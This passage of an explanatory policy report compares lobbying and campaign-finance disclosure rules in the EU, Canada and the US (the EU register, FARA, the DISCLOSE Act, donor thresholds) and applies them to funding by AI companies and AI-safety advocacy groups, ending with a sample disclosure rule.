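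The two easiest ways to avoid registering in the US, adding non-lobbying work and splitting the lobbying among several people, therefore don't work in Canada. The drawback is that small groups must register after little lobbying. A three-person AI policy nonprofit could pass eight hours by preparing for one important meeting, and would then have two months to register.

Canadian lobbyists, unlike American ones, must name the officials they spoke to, as the Sunlight Foundation's *Transparency Case Study* (2014) describes. The Canadian register therefore shows whether an AI company lobbied the minister responsible for a bill, but not how much the company spent on lobbying or which private donors funded a nonprofit's lobbying.

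### Twenty-eight registers and 50 indicators

Lobbying registers often contain poor information about money. *Lobbying in the Sunlight* (Lacy-Nichols, Baradar and colleagues, 2024) begins by combining 15 earlier checklists into 50 indicators of good lobbying disclosure. Eleven concern money, including spending on each issue, payments to trade associations, and the sources and amounts of income. Another 11 concern contacts with officials, such as who attended a meeting and what result the lobbyist wanted.

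In *Lobbying in the Shadows*, the same researchers (Lacy-Nichols, Baradar and colleagues, 2025) then applied the indicators to every national register they could find online. Starting from surveys of 128 countries, they found only 28 with such a register. None met all 50 indicators. Registers scored best on scope (which lobbyists, officials and activities they cover) and worst on finances and the "revolving door" (the movement of people between government and lobbying).

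Some of the low financial scores reflect the choice of indicators. The researchers acknowledge that this category is "especially US-centric", because many of its items come from a checklist for American states. They also left out enforcement, so a country could score well with rules that lobbyists ignore. The scores measure what a register publishes but not whether anyone uses it.

However, a separate comparison with simpler criteria supports the main finding. The *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, found lobbying registers in 29 of the countries it assessed. All of them require the name of the lobbyist or organization, but only 12 require the specific legislation being lobbied on and only 7 require lobbying budgets or spending. International IDEA's *Mapping and Analysing Lobbying Registers* (2024) warns that poor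 design can create "a false sense of security", so a register with only names may be worse than it looks.

Tracing money through companies has also become harder, because the public may now be unable to look up the owners of a company named in a lobbying register. The share of OECD members with rules requiring public registers of companies' real owners fell from 48 to 25 percent between 2022 and 2025. The main cause was a 2022 ruling by the EU's top court that unrestricted public access violated owners' privacy.

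### What the register reveals about the AI Act

Suppose an AI company spends €1.2 million a year lobbying the EU on the AI Act, copyright and data centers, including €300,000 for a consultancy. Its entry in the EU register would list the three subjects and the consultancy's name, and would give the total spending and the consultancy's fee as ranges. Readers could not tell from the entry how much the company spent on the AI Act, or whether it wanted the law to be stronger or weaker.

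Suppose a safety nonprofit has a budget of €2 million. One foundation gives €1 million, four technology executives give €150,000 each, and the rest comes from small gifts. The entry would name the foundation but not the executives, who together provided 30 percent of the budget, because each gave less than €200,000. It also would not show how much the nonprofit spent on lobbying, so its €2 million is not comparable to the company's €1.2 million. Both entries estimate the number of full-time staff who lobby, which is a fairer comparison.

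The register's totals therefore describe business lobbying much better than nonprofit lobbying. Large companies and trade bodies reported spending nearly €382 million on EU lobbying in 2025, up 50 percent from 2020, according to The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025*. That figure covers every industry, but only organizations that spent at least €1 million. Some of the growth may come from better reporting, since the stricter register began in 2021.

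Meeting records show who met whom and on what subject, but rarely what anyone asked for. A review of lobbying research, *Aiding empirical research on the commercial determinants of health*, found that studies of meetings mostly examined who had access, because the records seldom gave the lobbyist's position.

The best-known account of OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act comes from documents that Time magazine obtained through freedom-of-information requests and published in June 2023. In one, OpenAI argued to EU officials that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, a classification that would have brought much stricter duties. A reader could have learned from the register that OpenAI was interested in the Act, but not that it opposed this classification.

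The public record should be better for the revision of the EU's AI Act than for the original, because the Commission adopted its rule on publishing minutes in late 2024, after the Act was finished. The Commission proposed delaying and simplifying parts of the law in November 2025. The minutes could show what companies and nonprofits wanted from the revision, but they would add little to a list of meetings if they are vague.

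Officials can also gather views in ways these rules don't cover. In *By invitation only*, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) studied a different revision, that of the EU's laws on companies' environmental and social responsibilities. They argue that the Commission relied on a narrow set of closed-door consultations in which large companies and US-linked interests were overrepresented. They also warn that its planned new procedures do not require registration for "targeted consultations". If the Commission consulted on AI this way, a company could help shape a proposal without registering.

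### Has publishing meetings changed who gets them?

Business dominates access to the Commission even though the Commission publishes meetings. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026) reports that individual companies accounted for 40 percent of published meetings with commissioners' offices in the current Commission, and trade associations for 29 percent. Nonprofits accounted for 16 percent, down from 22 percent in the previous term.

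These figures don't show that transparency failed, because the balance might have been more uneven if officials could have kept their meetings secret. The Commission's priorities had also shifted from climate policy toward economic competitiveness, which gave it more reason to meet companies. To measure the effect of publication, researchers would need to compare officials who had to publish their meetings with similar officials who did not. They might be able to do this because the Commission extended its rules to managers, but only if they could find out whom the managers met before the rules covered them.

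The records have clearly let outsiders see the imbalance. Nonprofits can use this as evidence when they demand more meetings, though it does not oblige anyone to grant them.

### The EU's plan for lobbying by foreign governments

Foreign embassies are exempt from the EU register, but a consultancy that lobbies for a foreign government must name it as a client. More governments are hiring consultants instead of relying on diplomats, according to The Irish Times' *Why foreign governments are paying lobbyists to make their case in Brussels* (2026).

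The register covers only EU institutions, though, and just 16 of the 27 member countries regulate lobbying in general, according to European Parliament figures reported by The Brussels Times. The newspaper also reports that this has encouraged lobbying to shift to countries with less oversight. Such substitution between countries, rather than between channels, is plausible but hard to verify, because the countries with the least oversight also have the fewest records.

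In 2023, the European Commission proposed a directive that would require anyone lobbying for a non-EU government to register. A directive is an EU law that each member country must write into its own law. Parliament endorsed its version in November 2025 by 392 votes to 88, with 133 abstentions (European Parliament, *Transparency of lobbying carried out on behalf of a third country government*). National governments agreed on their version on December 2, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Transparency of interest representation*, 2026). The directive is not yet law because the two sides still have to negotiate a final text.

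It would have little direct effect on most AI lobbying. An American AI company that lobbies for itself is not acting for a foreign government, and neither is a Brussels think tank with a grant from an American foundation. But a consultancy paid by a foreign government to oppose part of the AI Act would have to register.

Civil society groups still worry about the directive because governments elsewhere have used "foreign agent" laws to discredit their critics. Parliament tries to prevent this in its version. In *European Parliament Approves Position on Foreign Interest Representation* (Power, 2025), the network Civil Society Europe welcomes that this version excludes grants and limits penalties to administrative fines, but complains that it does not define "third country sponsor" or make clear which civil society work is exempt. The Balkan Civil Society Development Network fears in *Transparency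 without stigmatisation* that governments in the Western Balkans and Turkey could cite the directive as EU approval for their own laws.

Defenders answer that the directive covers lobbying, not foreign funding in general. Adina Vălean, who led Parliament's work on it, said lawmakers "wanted to avoid any risk of stigmatization", according to La Milano. Parliament's text requires neutral registers and rules out penalties based on registration alone.

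These safeguards are useful, but negotiations may weaken them. The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026) reports that national governments want "minimum harmonisation", which normally means that the EU sets minimum rules and countries can adopt stricter ones. The country whose officials are being lobbied would also enforce the law. A government could then police groups that lobby against its own policies, which is what critics fear most.

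### Hungary's law on foreign-funded groups

A 2017 Hungarian law required associations and foundations that received more than about €20,000 a year from abroad to register as foreign-supported organizations. They had to put that label on their websites and publications and report their larger foreign donors to the state.

In June 2020, the EU's top court ruled that Hungary's law on foreign funding violated the free movement of capital and the rights to privacy and freedom of association. The court accepted that the public might need to know who funds groups with a strong influence on public debate. But Hungary had treated all foreign support above the threshold as suspect, whatever the group did with it. Hungary repealed the law the following year.

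In the AI debate, a law like this would label mostly one side, though it would look neutral about policy. A European safety group with a grant from a Californian foundation would have to call itself foreign-supported. The European office of a Californian AI company would not, because the law covered associations and foundations but not businesses, even though both would be using American money to influence European law.

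The EU register handles the same grant better. It would list the foundation if the grant exceeded a tenth of the group's budget, the same rule it applies to French or German donors, and it adds no warning about foreign money.

### The US Foreign Agents Registration Act

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), enacted in 1938, requires people who do political or public relations work in the US for a foreign "principal" to register with the Justice Department, report their income and spending, and label their materials. The principal can be a foreign government, company, foundation or individual. Willful violations can bring up to five years in prison.

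Whether FARA applies depends on a person or group's relationship with a foreign principal, not just on money. The person or group must act at the principal's "order, request, or under [its] direction or control". The word "request" worries nonprofits because funders and grantees often ask each other for help without either controlling the other.

Officials can use that uncertainty against groups they dislike. In 2018, Republican leaders of a House committee asked the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, whether its work in China meant it should register under FARA. A group that receives such a letter has to pay lawyers to answer it, and its critics can repeat the accusation, even though the letter is not a finding that the group broke the law. Supporters of the law reply that Americans need to know when a foreign government is behind a campaign, and that FARA requires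 agents to register without banning what they say.

No public case appears to exist of the Justice Department making an AI policy group register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). Whether it could would depend on the funding arrangement. If a British foundation gives an American safety group $500,000 for general support, and the group decides by itself to lobby for a bill, the group probably isn't the foundation's agent. If the foundation instead asks the group to brief ten senators on that bill, and the group agrees, the case for registration is much stronger. A lobbyist for a foreign AI company can often avoid FARA by registering under the ordinary US lobbying law, as long as a foreign government is not the main beneficiary.

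## Writing one disclosure rule for companies, foundations and campaign groups

A foundation's grant, a company's trade association dues and an investor's gift to a super PAC can all pay for the same ad about an AI bill. Existing US law treats the three payments differently. A single rule would apply to the ad, whatever the type of payment, and require disclosure of who paid for it.

The DISCLOSE Act is the most detailed model in Congress. Senator Whitehouse (2026) introduced it in March, updating a version from 2023. All 47 of its sponsors are Democrats or independents who caucus with them. The Brennan Center, which supports the bill, estimates dark money in the 2024 elections at a record $1.9 billion. The bill addresses most of the choices below, but only for campaign spending.

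### Which activities should count

Election spending is the narrowest trigger. Under the U.S. Senate's *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026), a company, union, super PAC or nonprofit other than a 501(c)(3) would have to report once it spent more than $10,000 on campaign activity in a two-year cycle. The bill counts any paid message, including one online, that promotes or attacks a federal candidate, even if it doesn't tell people how to vote. Public First Action's ad praising Josh Gottheimer would probably count.

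Courts usually uphold election disclosure, and it has worked well before. *Transparency and the First Amendment* (Graham, 2018) cites an estimate that outside groups disclosed 96.5 percent of their spending in the 2004 federal elections, soon after Congress extended the rules to more ads. But the law at the time also barred corporations and unions from using their general funds for those ads, so there was less money for donors to hide.

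A disclosure rule with an election trigger misses campaigns about policy. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that someone had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote articles that mostly favored the AI industry. Most of the posts didn't disclose any payment, but one was labeled an ad and mentioned Build American AI. (Model Republic is linked to the Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed.) The new DISCLOSE Act covers payments to influencers, but only for promoting or opposing a candidate, so it would not cover a post defending chip sales to China.

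A drafter could extend the rule to lobbying and paid public campaigns about legislation. It would then cover these posts, as well as ads that ask people to call their senators about an AI bill. But more small groups would have to keep records all year, and the rule would be harder to defend in court when no election was near.

Paid research is the hardest activity to cover. A rule for everyone who publishes on AI policy would include universities and newspapers, and might require a think tank to list its funders for a report that no legislator reads. A narrower rule could cover research only if the funder commissions it for a lobbying or advertising campaign, but funders could avoid that rule by giving general support and letting the think tank choose its topics.

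The rule should apply to the activities it covers regardless of the opinion expressed. US courts almost always strike down speech rules that single out a viewpoint. Sorting AI advocates by viewpoint would also be hard. Anthropic is an AI company that funds the safety side, and OpenAI opposed one California bill on children's use of chatbots and supported another. Horizon's critics have disagreed about which side its fellows favor. An official who had to label groups "industry" or "safety" could easily favor allies.

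A disclosure rule that ignores viewpoint can still favor one side if it covers only the activity the other side relies on. According to *The Influence Machine*, technology companies with major AI operations spent over $100 million on federal lobbying across all subjects in 2025. A rule limited to elections would miss all of that spending, while a rule limited to lobbying would miss both super PAC networks.

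### A dollar amount or a share of the budget

A small hypothetical group has one employee and a budget of $200,000. It receives $80,000 from a foundation, $12,000 from an engineer at an AI company, $3,000 each from ten other people, and $78,000 in smaller gifts. A large hypothetical group has a budget of $80 million. A company gives it $20 million, five investors give $5 million each, and 100 people give $200,000 each. The remaining $15 million comes in gifts of less than $10,000 each.

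| Donors the group must name | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| Those who give $10,000 or more | The foundation and the engineer (46% of the budget) | 106 donors (81%) |
| Those who give $100,000 or more | Nobody | 106 donors (81%) |
| Those who give 10% of the budget or more | The foundation (40%) | The company (25%) |
| Those who give $100,000 or 10% of the budget, whichever is lower | The foundation (40%) | 106 donors (81%) |

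A low dollar threshold exposes the engineer, whose $12,000 gift is unlikely to control the small group's policy but could cause trouble at work, while a high threshold hides the foundation that provides 40 percent of the group's budget. The 10 percent rule works well for the small group, but it lets the large group omit five people who gave $5 million each.

The combined rule avoids these problems, but it needs a minimum dollar amount. Without one, a club with a budget of $5,000 would have to name someone who gave $500. The rule also needs a fixed measure of the budget, such as the previous year's income, because a group can't know in March what it will raise by December. Membership dues have to count as gifts so that the rule also covers trade associations.

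The threshold makes little difference to the small group's workload. Suppose its employee needs two hours to check each named donor's details and three hours to complete a report. With quarterly reports, the $10,000 rule takes 16 hours a year and the combined rule takes 14. The number of reports matters much more, and the DISCLOSE Act requires a new one each time a group spends more than another $10,000. If the small group spent $99,000 on election ads in nine payments of $11,000, it would have to file nine reports, each within 24 hours. With the donor checks, that comes to 31 hours, probably in the group's busiest weeks, though the large group could easily absorb the same work.

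### Immediate donors and original sources

Naming immediate donors is easy because a group already knows who sent it money, but a donor can hide by giving through one intermediary. Arizona's traceback rule requires tracing money to its original source, but it puts most of the work on the group buying the ads.

The DISCLOSE Act would instead put the reporting duty on the organization that passes money to another group. That organization would have to file its own report if it discussed campaign spending with the recipient, or had reason to know that the recipient would spend at least $50,000 on campaigns within two years. Public First Action would have to report its donors when it funded its super PACs, and the super PACs would not have to ask for the names. This is easier for a small group at the end of the chain. But readers would have to trace the money through several reports, and an intermediary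 could claim that it had no reason to know what the recipient would do.

The bill's notices on ads are weaker than its reports. They list the largest payments to the ad's buyer, from up to five funders in some formats and two in others. An ad from Jobs and Democracy would therefore probably list Public First Action first, and one from Think Big would probably list Leading the Future first. The viewer would learn the amounts but would still need to look up who funded those groups. Arizona's notices name the original sources on the ad itself.

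### Gifts that donors restrict

A disclosure rule can leave out restricted gifts, list them like any other gift, or list them with their terms. The DISCLOSE Act leaves them out if the donor forbids campaign use in writing and the group keeps the money in a separate account. If the Act had applied in 2026, Public First Action would have had to name the donors of unrestricted gifts of $10,000 or more whom the public still can't identify, but it could have left out Anthropic, its largest known donor.

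This exemption is reasonable because a company that refuses to pay for election ads shouldn't appear on a list of the people who paid for them. But leaving the gift out hides the possibility that it freed other money for those ads. Listing the gift with its terms avoids both problems but makes the form longer. The company would also have to write its terms to match the law. If its terms bar only what the tax rules call political activity, the group might use the gift for an ad that praises a candidate and so counts as campaign spending under the bill.

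The bill also lets a group pay for all its election work from a separate fund and name only the donors to that fund (Senator Whitehouse, *The DISCLOSE Act of 2026*, 2026). The group can't move money into the fund from its general budget. This keeps the names of people who support its other work private, but someone who pays the group's rent and salaries, which an election campaign also needs, can stay anonymous too.

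### Vendors, deadlines and notices

The DISCLOSE Act requires groups to name anyone they pay more than $1,000 for campaign activity. This requirement would not have changed much for Think Big, which already lists the new company it pays for nearly everything. A rule would have to cover subcontractors to show who made the ads.

Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* argues that federal law already prohibits using a shell company to hide subcontractors. It describes a complaint against the Texas congressional candidate Brandon Herrera, whose 2026 campaign reported paying over 99 percent of its money to a business that doesn't seem to appear in any state's corporate records. An explicit duty to disclose subcontractors would settle the legal question. A group could meet it by writing contracts that require vendors to list any subcontractor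 paid more than $10,000. A one-person group that uses a single printer would have almost nothing to add, but a group that hires an advertising agency would depend on the agency to answer accurately.

Deadlines matter because groups can plan around them. In another complaint, Campaign Legal Center says that Lead Left PAC spent more than $2.4 million on ads in Democratic primaries and timed its activity to keep its donors secret until after the votes. That timing is legal, and a 24-hour deadline would largely prevent it but would be hard on volunteers. A compromise would require quarterly reports for most of the year and fast reports only for large payments shortly before an election. This works less well for lobbying, because the important vote on a bill may come with a few days' notice.

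A notice on the message reaches people who would never search a database, but it has room for only a few words. Congresswoman Marcy Kaptur's *Kaptur, Mullin Introduce the Sunlight on SuperPACs Act to Empower Voters* (2026) describes a bill that would make super PAC ads list their top three donors of $5,000 or more, with the amounts. Super PACs would already have the names, so the bill would add little work. But if a top donor was a 501(c)(4), the ad would name only that group, not the group's own donors.

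Donors' names alone may not be enough. Some of the ads Koltai examined never mentioned AI. A viewer who doesn't recognize the name Greg Brockman would learn more from "Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI". That adds only three words, and the super PAC already has to ask for donors' employers.

Paid posts need notices too, since they look like personal opinions. In August, California was considering fines for people who don't disclose that they were paid to post about politics (Austin, 2026, *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid*). Fining the person who posts is simple, but the sponsor is more likely to know the law and could be required to write the notice into the contract.

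### Donors at risk and enforcement

Arizona exempts only donors who face serious physical harm. The DISCLOSE Act also covers serious threats, harassment and reprisals, but not "social ostracism, negative commentary, or criticism". The engineer in the invented small group might qualify under the Act if her employer was likely to fire her. The group would have to prove this with specific evidence, and its one employee would probably need a lawyer to do so. The group would also have to apply again every four years, and the FEC would publish a redacted version of the application.

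A higher threshold would protect the engineer without requiring an application. It would not protect a large donor who faced real danger, so a rule also needs the exemption.

Someone also has to check the reports. The FEC has the expertise but had too few commissioners to act for most of the 2026 campaign. The tax authorities receive some donors' names but can't publish most of them. A new agency could cover elections, lobbying and public campaigns together, but it would cost money and take years to establish. Relying on complaints from opponents, as Arizona mostly does, means that organizations with many opponents get more scrutiny.

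Random audits would spread the scrutiny more evenly. If an agency publicly drew 5 percent of filers each year, a group could expect an audit about once every 20 years. Even one audit could take a one-person organization several weeks, so a drafter might limit audits of small groups to their largest gifts and let these groups correct a first mistake without a fine.

### The case against broader mandates

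Eric Wang, a campaign finance lawyer, argues in an analysis for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that most of these duties go too far. He accepts that the public should know who gives to candidates. But the Supreme Court has ruled that independent spending does not corrupt candidates, so the main remaining reason to disclose who funds it is to inform voters, and Wang doubts that voters use the information.

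He cites a 2014 poll in which more than half of Americans did not know who the Koch brothers were, despite years of publicity about their political giving. He also cites Primo's ballot measure experiment, in which participants could choose among 15 sources of information and were least interested in the two newspaper articles about campaign funding. Participants who read those two articles read three times as many articles overall as those who didn't, so the people who used the funding information were the ones who needed it least.

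Wang also thinks disclosure can make corruption easier. Public reports make it easier for a politician to verify who gave to an independent group, and so to reward donors and punish those who backed an opponent. In 2013, donors reportedly feared giving to a group that opposed Eliot Spitzer, a former New York governor, in case he won and retaliated. Wang adds that some politicians openly want disclosure to discourage speech. Senator Chuck Schumer, a sponsor of the 2026 DISCLOSE Act, said of the 2010 version that its "deterrent effect should not be underestimated".

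The argument about voters is stronger for obscure donors than for recognizable companies. Two child safety groups, already familiar with OpenAI, left its coalition when they learned it was paying. Few people need to read a filing if a reporter reads it and publishes the findings. The argument about retaliation is harder to answer, because politicians can use the same list that informs voters to see who hasn't given to them. But donors who want a reward can already prove their gifts by forwarding a receipt, so secrecy mainly protects those who give to the other side.

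Wang recommends higher thresholds that rise with inflation. He would prefer that independent groups report only their spending, and only when they buy ads. If a law must require groups to name donors, he would limit the requirement to donors who earmarked their gifts for the reported ad. A one-person group could easily comply, but the old FEC regulation used much the same test, which let Crossroads GPS avoid naming any donors.

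He also suggests considering a proposal by the political scientist Bruce Cain to publish donors' occupations instead of their names. A report might list $50 million from venture capitalists, for example. Voters would learn most of what they want to know about the donors' interests, and the engineer who gave $12,000 would stay anonymous. The proposal would do less to deter improper influence, because reporters couldn't connect a particular investor's gift with a favor from an official.

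### Restrictions on contractors and voluntary codes

No bill specifically about funding for AI advocacy appears to be before Congress, but some proposals target the same companies. In its report on AI money, Campaign Legal Center recommends rules that make it easier to "follow the money", stricter enforcement of super PACs' independence from candidates, and an end to unlimited election spending by corporations and billionaires. Ending unlimited spending would require overturning the legal framework that *Citizens United* helped create, which a disclosure law can't do.

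In *The Politics of AI* (2026), Bauer, an election lawyer, proposes using the 1940 ban on political contributions by federal contractors. The major AI companies sell services to the government. The ban has large gaps, but Bauer thinks the Supreme Court would probably uphold a stronger one. Senator Chris Van Hollen's *Van Hollen, Garcia Announce New Bill to Prevent Billionaires, Corporate Execs* (2026) describes a similar bill, which would extend the ban to contractors' executives and major shareholders. It would also require groups that don't name their donors to keep contractors' gifts separate and not use them in campaigns.

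If OpenAI and Anthropic both held government contracts, this bill would stop Greg Brockman from funding Leading the Future and Dario Amodei from funding Public First. It would apply to both sides, but unevenly, because a billionaire or foundation without such contracts could keep giving. It also wouldn't require other donors to disclose their gifts.

The politics have become somewhat more favorable. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and 90 percent of voters in exit polls called corruption a major or crucial factor in their vote, according to *The Clean House Compact* (Bonica and Grumbach, 2026). But a bill would normally need some Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature, so Bonica and Grumbach concentrate on reforms that the House can adopt alone. The current bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce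 them.

Organizations can adopt voluntary codes, such as the one some nonprofit newsrooms follow on naming donors, without legislation. These codes can also cover research and journalism, where a legal duty to disclose would be hardest to defend. Transformer has urged AI safety groups to name their donors without waiting for a law.

A voluntary rule is weak because the groups with the most to hide can decline to follow it. A group that discloses alone also gives its opponents a list of its donors and gets nothing back. Rival groups could agree to publish on the same day, or a foundation could make publication a condition of its grants. The grant condition is easier because only the foundation has to act, but it wouldn't affect groups that don't want foundation money.

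### A sample rule and four real arrangements

The rule below combines some of these options. It is only an example, and other combinations would give different results.

| Choice | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone who spends more than $50,000 a year on election messages, lobbying or paid public campaigns about laws |
| Which donors | Those who give $100,000 or 10% of the budget, whichever is lower, but never less than $10,000; dues count |
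| Intermediaries | The report names the original source and every intermediary |
| Restricted gifts | Listed separately, with their terms |
| Vendors | Everyone who receives $10,000 or more, including subcontractors |
| Timing | Quarterly, and within 48 hours for payments above $10,000 in the 60 days before an election |
| Notices | The three largest original sources, on ads, paid posts and written requests for endorsements |
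| Exemption | A reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals |
| Enforcement | One agency, using complaints and random audits |

OpenAI's child safety coalition would have had to name the company in the March emails that asked groups to endorse its principles. Its quarterly report would have shown how much OpenAI actually paid. The rule would not reveal who drafted the principles, or that Sam Altman also chairs a company that sells age verification. A company could avoid the notice by recruiting supporters by phone, or by giving money to an established children's charity that would run the campaign. If the charity had a budget of $20 million, a gift of $90,000 would stay off its report.

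**A restricted gift to a 501(c)(4).** Public First Action would have to list Anthropic's $40 million along with the ban on spending it on elections. It would also have to name the larger donors behind the $24.3 million it sent to its super PACs, and those names would appear on the ads. Readers still couldn't tell whether Anthropic's gifts had freed other money for elections. Build American AI would have the same duties, even if its ads never mentioned a candidate. Donors to either group who wanted privacy could keep each gift below $100,000 or support a think tank instead.

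The main donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC, are already public, so the rule would add little about them except a notice on the ads. It would reveal more about spending, because Think Big and American Mission would have to list the firms that made their ads and ran their polls. Reporters could then check whether any of those firms also worked for the candidates. The super PACs could respond by having Lantern and Summit Ridge, the new companies they paid through, hire their own staff, who would not be listed as subcontractors. If the enforcing agency couldn't act, as the FEC could not on the existing complaint, the super PACs could also leave out subcontractors with little risk.

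The rule would reveal nothing new about Horizon's foundation-funded fellows, because their work falls outside all three of its triggers. Good Ventures' grants would still appear on its tax returns, and any donors who gave through donor-advised funds would remain unidentified. The rule would also reveal nothing new about company money that pays for fellows in newsrooms. If it made campaigns less private, some donors would probably move their money into fellowships like these.

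A drafter could extend the rule to fellowships, but the rule would then have to cover a great deal of ordinary education and journalism. Congress could instead require its own offices to publish each fellow's name, the organization that pays the fellow's salary, and that organization's funders. The disclosure would take a few lines per office and would apply equally to a fellow paid by OpenAI.
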